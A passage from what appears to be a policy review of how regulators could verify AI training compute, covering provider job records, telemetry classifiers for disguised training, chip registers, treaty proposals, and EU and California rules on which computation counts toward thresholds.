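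This supports Seferis and Fist's second claim, that splitting a run sequentially makes no difference because the provider monitors the rate. It also makes the algorithm extremely sensitive. A customer that keeps 264 H100s busy for one hour reaches R, although it has used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute set by the EU threshold.

### How many false alarms are tolerable

Seferis and Fist accept false alarms in order to miss fewer runs. They argue that an unnecessary inspection is a small burden when only a few providers and a few companies can take part in frontier training. Heim and colleagues, however, warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high in practice, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator.

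Seferis and Fist's reply is convincing for customers with tens of thousands of chips. An inspector could visit every such customer, and each could explain a job like job 4 by showing that it served a finished model. The reply is weaker for customers with a few hundred chips, because far more organisations can afford a cluster of that size than a frontier run.

A higher R would reduce the number of customers the verifier has to inspect. If R were set at the rate of a run that uses 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, a customer would need about 2,900 H100s at 40% utilisation to trigger it. The verifier would still notice slower runs when their total reached 10^25 FLOP. It would lose some advance warning, which matters for the EU's notification deadline, but this still seems better than inspecting every customer with 264 chips.

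### Missing jobs and too many combinations

Algorithm 2's sums exclude Job 5 and would exclude any other "non-training" job, however many there were. This hardly matters for jobs that run one after another, since a series of jobs below R can't reach 10^25 FLOP within three years. It matters more for jobs that run at the same time, because their rates add up, but Algorithm 1 tests each job separately and removes it before Algorithm 2 can check for data exchange.

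The verifier can close this gap for a known customer by keeping a running total of all the compute the customer uses, as in Heim and colleagues' upper bound. Ansari describes a proposal in which providers track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold, without needing to see any code or data.

Algorithm 2 also searches all subsets of jobs, and their number doubles with each additional job. Five jobs have 31 possible combinations, 30 have more than a billion, and 50 have about 10^15. A verifier who only wants to know whether some combination crosses the threshold can avoid this search. Every job adds to the total, so the verifier only needs to check the largest permitted combination, and standard scheduling methods can find the largest set of non-overlapping jobs without trying every combination.

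It is harder to identify which jobs made up a training run. In the ledger, five combinations of jobs cross the threshold, but only one consists entirely of jobs that trained X. With hundreds of jobs, a verifier might find millions of combinations above 10^25 and be unable to tell from the sums which one was the run.

### One customer at a time

The pseudo-code takes a single customer's identifier as input. If job 1 belonged to a different account and job 4 didn't exist, the recorded totals would be 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP for one account and 7.5 × 10^24 for the other, both below the threshold. The verifier can add them only if it knows that the two accounts have the same owner, which depends on identity checks and on providers sharing their results.

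When a training run is split into parallel jobs, the jobs must exchange data, which leaves another kind of evidence. Third, Seferis and Fist claim that their method detects these splits unless the jobs can train almost independently. They argue that a training job normally has no reason to send data outside its cluster, so even a thousandth of the usual traffic between machines would stand out, especially if it occurred at regular intervals. They concede that the method would fail if developers learned to train frontier models with almost no data exchange. Low-communication training has already sharply reduced this exchange for smaller models.

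Seeing the traffic from one end may not be enough to detect parallel splits. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites Seferis and Fist's concrete proposal for countering them, but concludes that detection will be difficult unless providers share information. It also finds that work on identity checks and workload monitoring is progressing too slowly.

A treaty would make the problem even harder. Scher and Thiergart say that a verifier should then assume that all of a cloud's customers may be working for one actor. The verifier could no longer use customer names to narrow down which jobs to add together. A fleet of 100,000 H100s performs about 130 times the EU threshold in a year, so a sum over all customers would always exceed it. The verifier would need evidence from the jobs themselves to tell which ones belong to the same training run.

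### Telling training from other work

Seferis and Fist support their claims with reasoning alone, without running experiments or applying their algorithms to any provider's logs. Researchers have since tested one part of the problem, whether measurements from a chip can be used to tell if it is training a model.

A reliable classifier would remove job 4 from the ledger, leaving only combinations that consist of X's training. It would also let a provider clear most customers that exceed a low rate limit. But a provider might clear a disguised training job by mistake, and the job would then be missing from every sum.

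Two months after Ansari noted the lack of systematic tests against disguised work, Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, published a test of this kind. They read nine built-in measurements once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Reading them doesn't noticeably slow the work or reveal the model or its data. The test covered nine models of Nvidia GPU and 1,404 runs:

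- 867 training runs, of which 421 were disguised;
- 352 runs of finished models;
- 185 runs of other work, such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

The classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It missed 1.1% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. At that rate, a provider with 200 large jobs that weren't training would wrongly flag about six of them, which an inspector could handle. With 100,000 small ones, it would wrongly flag about 3,000, so it makes sense to filter by size first.

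Rahman and Tajdari then tested the classifier over five rounds against 20 families of disguise. When they left one family out of training to imitate an unfamiliar method, the classifier recognised that family 92.2% of the time on average. It did worst on disguises designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, for which detection rates ranged from 43% to 87%. Once trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time.

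Detection was better, at 99.6% or more, when several chips worked together, because their communication produced extra signals. This is encouraging for large runs, but the biggest test used eight chips and a frontier run uses thousands. Rahman and Tajdari also classified only short stretches of work, on machines they controlled. Nobody has shown the same accuracy for whole jobs in a commercial cluster, where hardware fails and customers use software the classifier wasn't trained on.

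They argue that Seferis and Fist's defence would fail if customers could disguise training from the provider. That is slightly overstated, because Algorithm 1 uses only quantities and would still detect a large disguised job. The claim does hold for any version that uses a classifier to reduce false alarms, and a workable version probably needs one.

Scher and Thiergart also consider monitoring a chip's memory for changes to the model's weights, which happen repeatedly in training but not when running a finished model. They think this monitoring could be ready in under three years. They expect number formats to be less useful for telling the two apart, because developers use low-precision formats for both.

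### When the provider controls the measurements

A customer that rents machines controls the software it runs, but the provider controls the underlying system and can read the chip's measurements directly. Provider records are therefore most credible when the provider and the developer are independent companies.

Many leading developers own their data centres or have close financial ties to a provider. Heim and colleagues warn that the developer and provider may then both have strong incentives to report falsely, and recommend extra outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers. Erben and colleagues also say that provider data may be less useful when the provider and developer are closely connected or belong to the same company.

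*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a company, with privileged control of the machine, could reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that current commercial GPUs have no monitoring that reveals tampering. The paper instead proposes sending the chip timed calculations and inferring from late answers that it is busy with other work. This gives a rough indication of use but doesn't reveal whether the other work is training.

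An external sensor can monitor a chip without relying on the chip's own counters. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Using these recordings, a classifier distinguished between training a model, running a finished one and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights.

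The researchers also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of recordings for three of the disguises and 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that checked for the dip in power raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, which would make them expensive to use on a large run.

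This is good evidence that power use can reveal training without the operator's cooperation, but it comes from one chip. A regulator would have to install probes in the data centre, protect them from tampering and probably monitor them on site. That is much more intrusive than asking a provider for billing records. It also gives up the main practical advantage of linking, which is that most of the data already exists.

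### Getting the data to the regulator

Erben and colleagues think comparing a developer's declared compute with provider data is technically feasible for the EU but harder to arrange legally. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the regulator would have to enforce EU law abroad or rely on agreements with other governments.

A voluntary version may be worth considering, in which developers would ask their providers for usage data to support a declaration and providers could refuse. It could soon give a regulator independent evidence about declared runs at little cost. It would do much less to reveal undeclared runs, because a developer trying to hide one would have no reason to ask for the data.

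## The case for counting chips or regulating companies instead of attributing work to runs

Declarations and linked jobs can both miss part of a training run, and some researchers conclude that a run's total is too unreliable to be the basis for a legal duty or a treaty limit. One alternative is to count the chips that people own, which an inspector can check without knowing what they were used for. Another is to regulate large AI companies themselves, regardless of how much compute was used to train any one model.

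### Registering every cluster above a set size

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, contains a draft treaty that relies heavily on counting hardware. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from inspectors, and smaller runs would need none. For models that predate the treaty, it would ban further training above 10^23 FLOP.

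Limits like these would normally require someone to measure runs. To reduce that work, the treaty makes each country place every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, in a facility that it declares to a technical body. Chips count as one cluster in any of these cases:

- they are in the same place;
- the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total;
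- they are networked to work on the same job.

The country then has 120 days to submit a register that lists each cluster's location, its chips by type, quantity and serial number, and the connections between them, but not how the chips have been used. It must update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip stays on the register until inspectors certify that its owner has destroyed it.

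To compare chips, the treaty multiplies each chip's rate by the number of bits in the number format. An H100 therefore gets the same score at 16 bits as at 8, which avoids the uncertainty over formats that affects estimates of a run's total.

The limit of 16 is a compromise. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few private individuals.

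Other proposals set much higher starting thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of them with numerical thresholds. Miotti's proposal begins regulating hardware at 10^17 FLOP/s and Aguirre's at 10^18, or roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s at their 16-bit rate. Both also prohibit computing above a maximum rate, 10^19 FLOP/s for Miotti and 10^20 for Aguirre, and ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP. Reaching that total would take only 116 days at Aguirre's maximum rate but more than three years at Miotti's, so Miotti's rate limit alone would largely prevent runs of that size.

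### What a chip count proves about a small owner

A count of chips gives a ceiling on the work their owner could have done:

**ceiling in FLOP = number of chips × peak rate × time**

Counting chips uses the formula for a run's total with utilisation fixed at 100%. Because no chip can exceed its peak rate, the verifier doesn't need usage logs or job identifiers, and doesn't have to trust the owner's account of the work. To be safe, the verifier should use the peak rate for the fastest number format in which developers train. For an H100, this is assumed here to be the 8-bit rate, about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

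At that rate, 16 H100s can perform at most 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP in a year and would need ten years to reach the EU threshold. Scher and colleagues assume a more realistic utilisation of 50%, at which the same chips take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An unregistered cluster could therefore complete a run that should have had approval, but a banned run would take too long to be practical. Scher and colleagues accept the smaller violation because models trained with around 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless.

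The same calculation would help a regulator with a higher threshold. Anyone with fewer than 160 H100s cannot complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a year, and reaching California's threshold of 10^26 in that time takes about 1,600. A regulator with a reliable chip register could clear every owner with fewer chips than its threshold requires, without examining any jobs.

But the ceiling applies only to the chips in the count. A company that owns 16 H100s can rent 10,000 more, so the verifier would also need the company's rental bills and the upper bound that Heim and colleagues derive from such bills.

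### Limiting memory as well as speed

Several small owners might also train one model together, which low-communication training makes easier. The treaty would count their chips as a single cluster because they are working on the same job, so applying it would require attributing work to runs, which counting chips was meant to avoid. An inspector who visits one owner and counts 16 chips can't tell from that count that others are involved.

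One response to distributed training is to limit chip memory. The draft treaty caps an unregistered cluster at 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) credits the idea to Rahman and thinks a memory limit might be enough to deal with distributed training.

The limit works because chips must hold a model in memory to train it. If each site keeps its own full copy, as many low-communication methods require, the memory at one site limits the size of the model, however many sites take part. At two bytes per weight, 1,280 gigabytes could store 640 billion weights. But training also requires space for the corrections to the weights and for running averages of past corrections. A common set-up uses about 16 bytes per weight in total, so the largest model would have about 80 billion weights, about a fifth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

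The memory limit also matters for newer chips. Nvidia's H200 calculates as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. A limit on speed alone would allow an owner to keep 16 H200s, but the treaty's memory limit allows only nine.

A developer can still use a great deal of compute on a smaller model by training it on more data, so the memory limit makes a large joint run less productive but doesn't cap its total compute. Barnett doesn't claim the limit is certain to work. If it proved insufficient, he would consider a lower limit on cluster size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though a competent adversary might disguise them. Scher and colleagues mention lowering the cluster limit to eight H100s as a possibility. Each reduction covers more owners and makes the inspections more intrusive.

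The limit on unregistered chips would have to fall anyway as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, keeping the same assurance about what unregistered chips can produce would mean lowering the limit from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two. Barnett cites estimates of progress as high as sixtyfold a year. The treaty therefore also restricts AI research, which Scher and colleagues call normally a bad idea but necessary here. A chip register would be much easier to justify without the research restrictions, but its limit would soon be out of date.

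### The ceiling for a large laboratory

For the largest developers, the ceiling is too high to rule out any run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates how much computing capacity five of them had at the end of 2025 in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last two columns of the table show how long each developer's chips would take to pass the EU and Californian thresholds, assuming 40% utilisation and about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip.

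| Developer | H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 (1,251,000–2,185,000) | 4.0 hours | 1.7 days |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 (1,008,000–2,549,000) | 4.4 hours | 1.8 days |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 (842,000–1,717,000) | 5.8 hours | 2.4 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 (606,000–1,638,000) | 7.0 hours | 2.9 days |
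| SpaceXAI | 615,000 (551,000–700,000) | 11.3 hours | 4.7 days |

These times already account for realistic utilisation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines an H100-equivalent by the 8-bit rate. At that rate and full utilisation, OpenAI's chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in 48 minutes.

The uncertainty in the estimates hardly affects the conclusion. Epoch AI derived OpenAI's figure from the 1.9 gigawatts of power the company disclosed and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, came to 1.64 million. Even at the bottom of the interval in the table, the chips would need only 5.6 hours to reach the EU threshold.

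No developer uses all its chips for one run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and development and the other half to serve users. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments and other work rather than final training runs. At 40% utilisation, OpenAI's chips could perform about 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, or 2,200 times the EU threshold. Nobody could tell from that figure alone whether the company had trained one model above the threshold or fifty.

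Ownership is a further problem because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. A register of owners would list most of it under companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. To calculate a ceiling for a developer, the verifier would need to know who was using the chips and when.

The draft treaty would send inspectors to large facilities, at first with continuous physical access to the chips. Their main task would be to distinguish training from running finished models. This is simpler than dividing the work among runs, but the treaty's exemption for small runs complicates it. A facility with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs 10^22 FLOP in about four minutes. If its operator reported a long series of exempt runs, the inspectors would have to find out whether those runs trained separate models or a single one.

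Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical way to restore a useful ceiling in large facilities. Operators would divide their chips into groups, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry the text that a finished model produces but not the updates that groups would need to exchange in training, so each group would have its own ceiling. A group of 128 H100s, the size they use as an example, would need at least 15 months to reach 10^25 FLOP. It could reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 in 46 days, so enforcing that limit would require smaller groups. Scher and Thiergart think the method needs only minor changes to existing technology. It would suit facilities that mostly serve users, but a developer could no longer train a large model there.

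### Ball's objection to published thresholds

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejects compute thresholds for any lasting regulation. He wrote *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. One of his examples is a rule requiring data centres to check the identity of customers who rent enough compute to train a large model. He argues that the government, by publishing the amount, tells anyone who wants to avoid the check how much compute they can use at each facility without triggering it.

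The possibility of splitting a run between sites is a good argument against a trigger that applies to each facility separately. It is a weaker argument against the EU's threshold, which applies to all the compute behind a model, wherever the developer used it. Splitting the run doesn't change the developer's legal duties, only the chance that a regulator notices. The trigger for a record can also be far below the threshold for a duty, though a lower trigger brings more customers under scrutiny. Seferis and Fist's method, for example, examines jobs at a hundredth of the legal threshold.

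Ball himself didn't expect OpenAI or other leading companies to hide their compute in this way, and he thought it unlikely that developers would train models over millions of personal devices. He also accepted thresholds as a first draft, suited to making a few large companies talk to the government.

His other objection concerns developers who hide nothing. Compute gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually reaches start-ups and other small developers. If lawmakers raise the threshold to spare these developers, they also exempt models that have become more capable at the same compute. Ball notes that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion weights matched it on important benchmarks. He also points to OpenAI's o1 models, which improve their answers by computing for longer when a user asks a question. He thought SB 1047 probably would not have covered o1-preview or o1-mini,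 although it was meant to regulate the next generation of advanced models.

Later versions of SB 1047 required a training run to cost more than $100 million as well as exceed a compute threshold. As prices fall, $100 million buys more compute, so the combined threshold rises without a new law. This protects small companies but does not address capable models that need less compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why training compute appealed to lawmakers. While larger training runs were the main source of progress, regulators could track the leading companies through their use of chips and energy, and roughly predict what a new model would be able to do. If progress came increasingly from other sources, even a perfect sum of chip records would not restore these advantages.

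### Mueller's objection to singling out AI

In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Milton Mueller (2024), a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, goes further and rejects "AI" as a useful name for anything governments might regulate. He describes a worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software, and in *It's just distributed computing* he presents AI as a general function of this system. In case studies, he traces large machine-learning applications back to the rise of the internet and finds that they raised the same public concerns then as now.

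If Mueller is right, a verifier who tries to separate AI training from other computing is looking for a boundary that doesn't exist. In a conference abstract for *Rethinking AI Governance*, he adds that proposals to govern AI tend to be unworkable or require extraordinary centralisation of power.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which a regulator can find and count whatever the work is called, even if machine learning is as old as the internet. In tests, classifiers have also recognised training with fairly high accuracy. Mueller has a stronger case where AI chips are hard to distinguish from other advanced chips, and Scher and colleagues admit that there is no sharp line between the two. They avoid drawing one by measuring a cluster's total capacity and requiring monitoring if its owner could configure it for AI, which also covers some computing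 unrelated to AI.

The concern about power also applies to the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, under which inspectors approve training code and governments restrict research and keep track of researchers. They acknowledge that a government could misuse these powers, but reply that a few people in control of a superintelligent system would have far more power. That may justify the treaty to someone who shares their view of the danger, but it doesn't justify giving an ordinary regulator the same powers in order to enforce reporting rules.

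### Making the company the unit of regulation

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Under such a law, a company's duties would not depend on whether one of its models took 0.9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. They could apply to everything the company develops, including models that improve through methods a training compute total doesn't capture.

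According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering a version of this idea, a self-regulatory organisation for AI whose rules would have the force of law and bind all frontier developers. The organisation would enforce the rules itself, and companies could appeal to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. Critics fear that industry would capture it or that its rules would stifle development.

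Regulating companies still requires a test for which companies are covered. The test could be spending, revenue or total computing capacity, none of which requires attributing compute to runs. Suppose a law covered every developer that uses more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. All five developers in Epoch AI's table would be far above that threshold even at the low end of their intervals, so large errors in the estimates would not change whether they are covered.

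Deciding what counts as part of the company can be difficult. Epoch AI had trouble separating Google DeepMind's compute from the compute used for Google's other products, and its figures for Meta have the same problem. A developer might also divide its work among several legal entities. Lawmakers could treat companies under common control as one, but a regulator would then have to establish who controls whom.

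The more serious weakness is that a company-level test can miss a small company with one large run. The example run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP took 14.4 million chip-hours, which would cost about $29 million at around $2 an hour, roughly the price of renting an H100 in late 2024. A company could spend this on a single model and remain well below the cutoff of any test designed for the largest developers. Lowering the cutoff to include it would also bring in many businesses that use AI chips without training anything large, which the threshold on training compute is meant to distinguish from companies that do.

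### Thresholds as a first filter

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* offers the best general defence of run totals. It treats a threshold as a filter that selects models for further scrutiny, such as tests of what they can do, and accepts that compute doesn't track every risk. Compute is practical for this purpose because developers can estimate it before training begins, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies. The article recommends that lawmakers include a mechanism for updating the threshold, which would ease Ball's dilemma without removing it.

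A compute threshold used as a filter can tolerate considerable error. If two methods give estimates that differ by a factor of two for a model near the threshold, the regulator can test the model and decide based on the results. Testing therefore answers the objection that compute is an imprecise measure of danger, but the regulator can't test a model if it never learns of the training run.

Regulators can combine a chip count with company-based rules. The count can clear the smallest owners, provided they rent no other chips, and the rules can cover the largest developers without anyone measuring their runs. For developers in between, with hundreds or a few thousand chips, a regulator still needs to know which work belonged to which run.

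## Which computation belongs to a run, and what serves several models

The chip records for a new model cover its main training run, trial runs, crashed jobs, tests and the production of synthetic training data. Before adding up the records, a verifier needs a rule for which of this work counts, because the choice of rule alone can determine whether a model is above or below a compute threshold.

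### What the rules include

The most detailed rule is in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which defines training compute in two ways. For the 10^23 FLOP test of whether a model is general-purpose, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, it counts cumulative compute, meaning all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

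The wider definition follows an explanatory passage in the AI Act that mentions pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a model learns from a very large amount of general data. Fine-tuning adjusts the model afterwards, usually with much less data. Synthetic data is training data that a model has produced.

Developers may use any estimation method that they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A model reported at 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore have taken 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

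*California SB 53* (2025) has a much shorter definition, which sets the threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A verifier whose counters record only floating-point work could therefore miss some of the total. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, experiments or repeated work. California's Department of Technology must review it every year, starting by January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

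Erben and colleagues propose a general default for the EU. A developer would count all computation that directly contributes to weight updates in a model it deploys, unless a specific exclusion with clear criteria applies. They warn that any definition gives developers a reason to prefer techniques that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose. They also think writing a rule for every technique is impractical, because new ones may appear within a year.

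Which computation counts depends largely on how "directly" is read. The table below applies the Commission's cumulative definition and a narrow reading of "direct weight updates" to the same invented records.

| Work in the records | 10^24 FLOP | Commission's cumulative total | Direct weight updates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory runs whose weights the developer discarded | 3.0 | No | No |
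| Pre-training | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Steps repeated after crashes | 0.5 | Probably not | Probably not |
| Values recalculated to save memory | 1.5 | No | No |
| Generating private training text | 1.5 | Yes | No |
| Generating attempts for reinforcement learning | 2.0 | Probably yes | No |
| Updating weights in reinforcement learning | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Training a separate model to score the attempts | 0.3 | No | No |
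| Safety tests and other evaluations | 0.2 | No | No |
| **Total** | **16.0** | **10.5** | **7.0** |

The chips performed 1.6 × 10^25 operations, of which 1.05 × 10^25 count towards the EU threshold. On the narrow reading, only 0.7 × 10^25 would count. SB 53 clearly covers the same 0.7 × 10^25 and arguably covers the reinforcement learning attempts, but its wording is unclear about whether the generated text counts.

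### Experiments, crashes and recalculated values

The European Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through lessons people learn from it, such as exploratory research that leads to better training methods, or failed synthetic data experiments whose results the developer discards. But if the developer abandons a run and later starts the final run from its weights, the compute used to produce those weights counts toward the new model's total. Chip records look the same whether or not the developer reused the weights, so the verifier has to trace where the final model's weights came from, for example through stored checkpoints.

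The exclusion covers a lot of compute. If OpenAI still divides its research compute as Epoch AI estimated for 2024, experiments and other work outside final training runs use more than a quarter of all its compute. For a company with the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, that is at least 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP a year, or 550 times the EU threshold. Some of the other work, such as generating training data, may still count toward a run's total. A verifier who accepts the label "experiment" without checking it therefore leaves out enough compute to train hundreds of large models.

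A smaller problem is that crashes make a run repeat work. When a chip fails, the developer usually restarts the run from the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. The chips actually perform these operations twice, unlike a single operation that two systems logged. If a failure stopped the example cluster of 10,000 chips every five hours and the developer saved a checkpoint each hour, the run would lose half an hour of work on average in every five hours, or 10%. About 0.2 × 10^25 of the example run's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would then be repeated work.

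The Commission's list of exclusions doesn't mention training steps repeated after a crash. They probably fall outside both definitions, because the lost updates never reached the final model. A sensible verifier would count them unless the developer can document the crashes with restart times and checkpoints that match the chip records.

The Commission's guidelines explicitly exclude the second calculation when a developer recalculates values to save memory. The surplus in Scher and Thiergart's example of a run that looked larger than its declaration therefore doesn't count, but a chip's own counters will still include it. If a developer recalculates everything, each token takes about eight operations per weight instead of six. A counter reading of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would then correspond to 0.9 × 10^25 under the Commission's rule, which is below the threshold. The verifier needs the run's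 memory settings to make this correction.

### Chips that only generate data

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Developers often assign most of the chips to generating attempts and the rest to updating the weights.

By the usual rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains on every attempt, generation accounts for 2 out of 8 operations, or 25%. If it keeps one attempt in ten, it uses 20 operations for generation for every 6 for training, so generation accounts for 77% of the compute. In that case, counting only the weight updates would understate this phase's compute by a factor of more than four.

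The European Commission requires developers to count the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including data they discard. In its example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. The Commission doesn't discuss reinforcement learning attempts by name, but the same rule should cover them because they are also private data that a model generates for training.

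Chips that generate attempts for training are easy to miss in chip records. They do much the same calculations as chips that serve a finished model to users, so a classifier could label their work as serving. But the generating chips need new weights every so often as training proceeds. A verifier could look for these transfers, or for a shared job identifier that links the generating chips to those updating the weights.

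It is hard to establish how much of a developer's total this involves. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that pre-training still took most of the training compute, but that DeepSeek-R1 had used about 20% for later training, which pointed to a possible shift. They added that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. They found that DeepSeek was the only company with specialised reasoning models that had shared details of its methods or its division of compute. One model is weak evidence for a trend across the industry, and a figure for 2026 would be a guess.

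Computation after pre-training can decide a model's legal status even if it makes up only 20% of the total. If pre-training takes 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and makes up the other 80%, the whole run takes about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A verifier who stopped counting at the end of pre-training would wrongly place the run below the EU threshold.

The Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models, which score a model's attempts, and value functions, which estimate how well an attempt is likely to turn out. The exclusion refers only to training these separate models, so it is less clear whether the compute for running them counts. That compute could be substantial if a large model scores millions of attempts.

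The Commission also excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to distinguish that data from other public material. This is reasonable for a company that collects text from the internet without knowing who or what wrote it, but harder to justify for one that generated the data itself, since its own chip records show the compute used. As worded, the exclusion appears to apply to both companies. A developer that claims its synthetic data is public therefore needs to give the verifier evidence, such as a publication date and a copy that matches the training data.

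### Teacher models

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher, but the rule on synthetic data covers text that the teacher generates for the student. Generating this text can take much more compute than training the student.

Suppose a teacher with 400 billion weights writes a trillion tokens, and a student with 8 billion weights trains on all of them once:

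- generating the text takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8.0 × 10^23 FLOP;
- training the student takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

The student's cumulative total is about 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and 94% of it comes from chips that never updated the student's weights. The teacher's own training does not count, though it may have taken more than 10^25 FLOP. Only direct weight updates count toward the 10^23 FLOP test, so the student would fall below that threshold, at 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission could still regard the student as a general-purpose model if it performed a wide range of tasks well, because the test is only indicative.

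The rules are less clear when one company makes both the teacher and the student. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A student that counts as a version of the teacher shares the teacher's duties whatever its own compute, while a separate model starts with a total far below 10^25. The Commission doesn't explain in its guidelines how to choose between these readings.

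Regulators and companies may settle questions like this in private. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes answers from the AI Office, which has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when these don't bring a company into compliance. Private discussions allow expert judgment on difficult cases, but other developers and outside verifiers may not learn what was decided.

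### Merged models and training without an end

Developers can also create a model by averaging the weights of existing ones. The averaging takes hardly any compute, so a record of that job alone would miss nearly all the compute behind the merged model. The European Commission requires the total to include the compute used to train the original models. Two models trained separately with 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP each would give a merged model a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

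If both of the merged models had started from one base model that took 5.0 × 10^24 operations to train, and each had then received another 1.0 × 10^24, the merged model's total should be 7.0 × 10^24. Adding the two models' published totals would count the base training twice. A verifier therefore needs to know which earlier models each one was built from, as well as their totals.

Continuous training makes it hard to decide when to stop counting. For example, a model that used 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP before release and then receives monthly updates of 0.3 × 10^24 FLOP will have used 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP after three months. The fourth update takes it past the EU threshold, although no single update is large.

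The Commission expects developers to monitor compute throughout a model's lifecycle, from the large pre-training run through its time on the market. This seems the better reading of the AI Act. A developer might object that the Act refers to improving a model "prior to deployment", but that passage describes what the total includes without excluding later work. SB 53 is clearer because it expressly includes subsequent modifications. Under either law, the verifier should keep a running total for each model and add to it with every update.

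That still requires deciding when an updated model becomes a new one. Erben and colleagues cite OpenAI's frequent updates as an example of how hard this is to tell. If a new model starts from the old one's weights, its compute total should include the earlier training anyway, so the decision matters less for the total than it first appears.

### One computation behind several models

When several models use the same earlier work, the verifier has to decide whether each model's total should include all of it. Suppose a company trains a base model with 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP and fine-tunes it into five products. The table compares full attribution, which adds the whole base run to every product's total, with dividing it equally among the five.

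| Product | Its own fine-tuning (10^24 FLOP) | Total with the whole base | Total with a fifth of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| C | 1.0 | 9.0 | 2.6 |
| D | 1.5 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| E | 2.5 | 10.5 | 4.1 |
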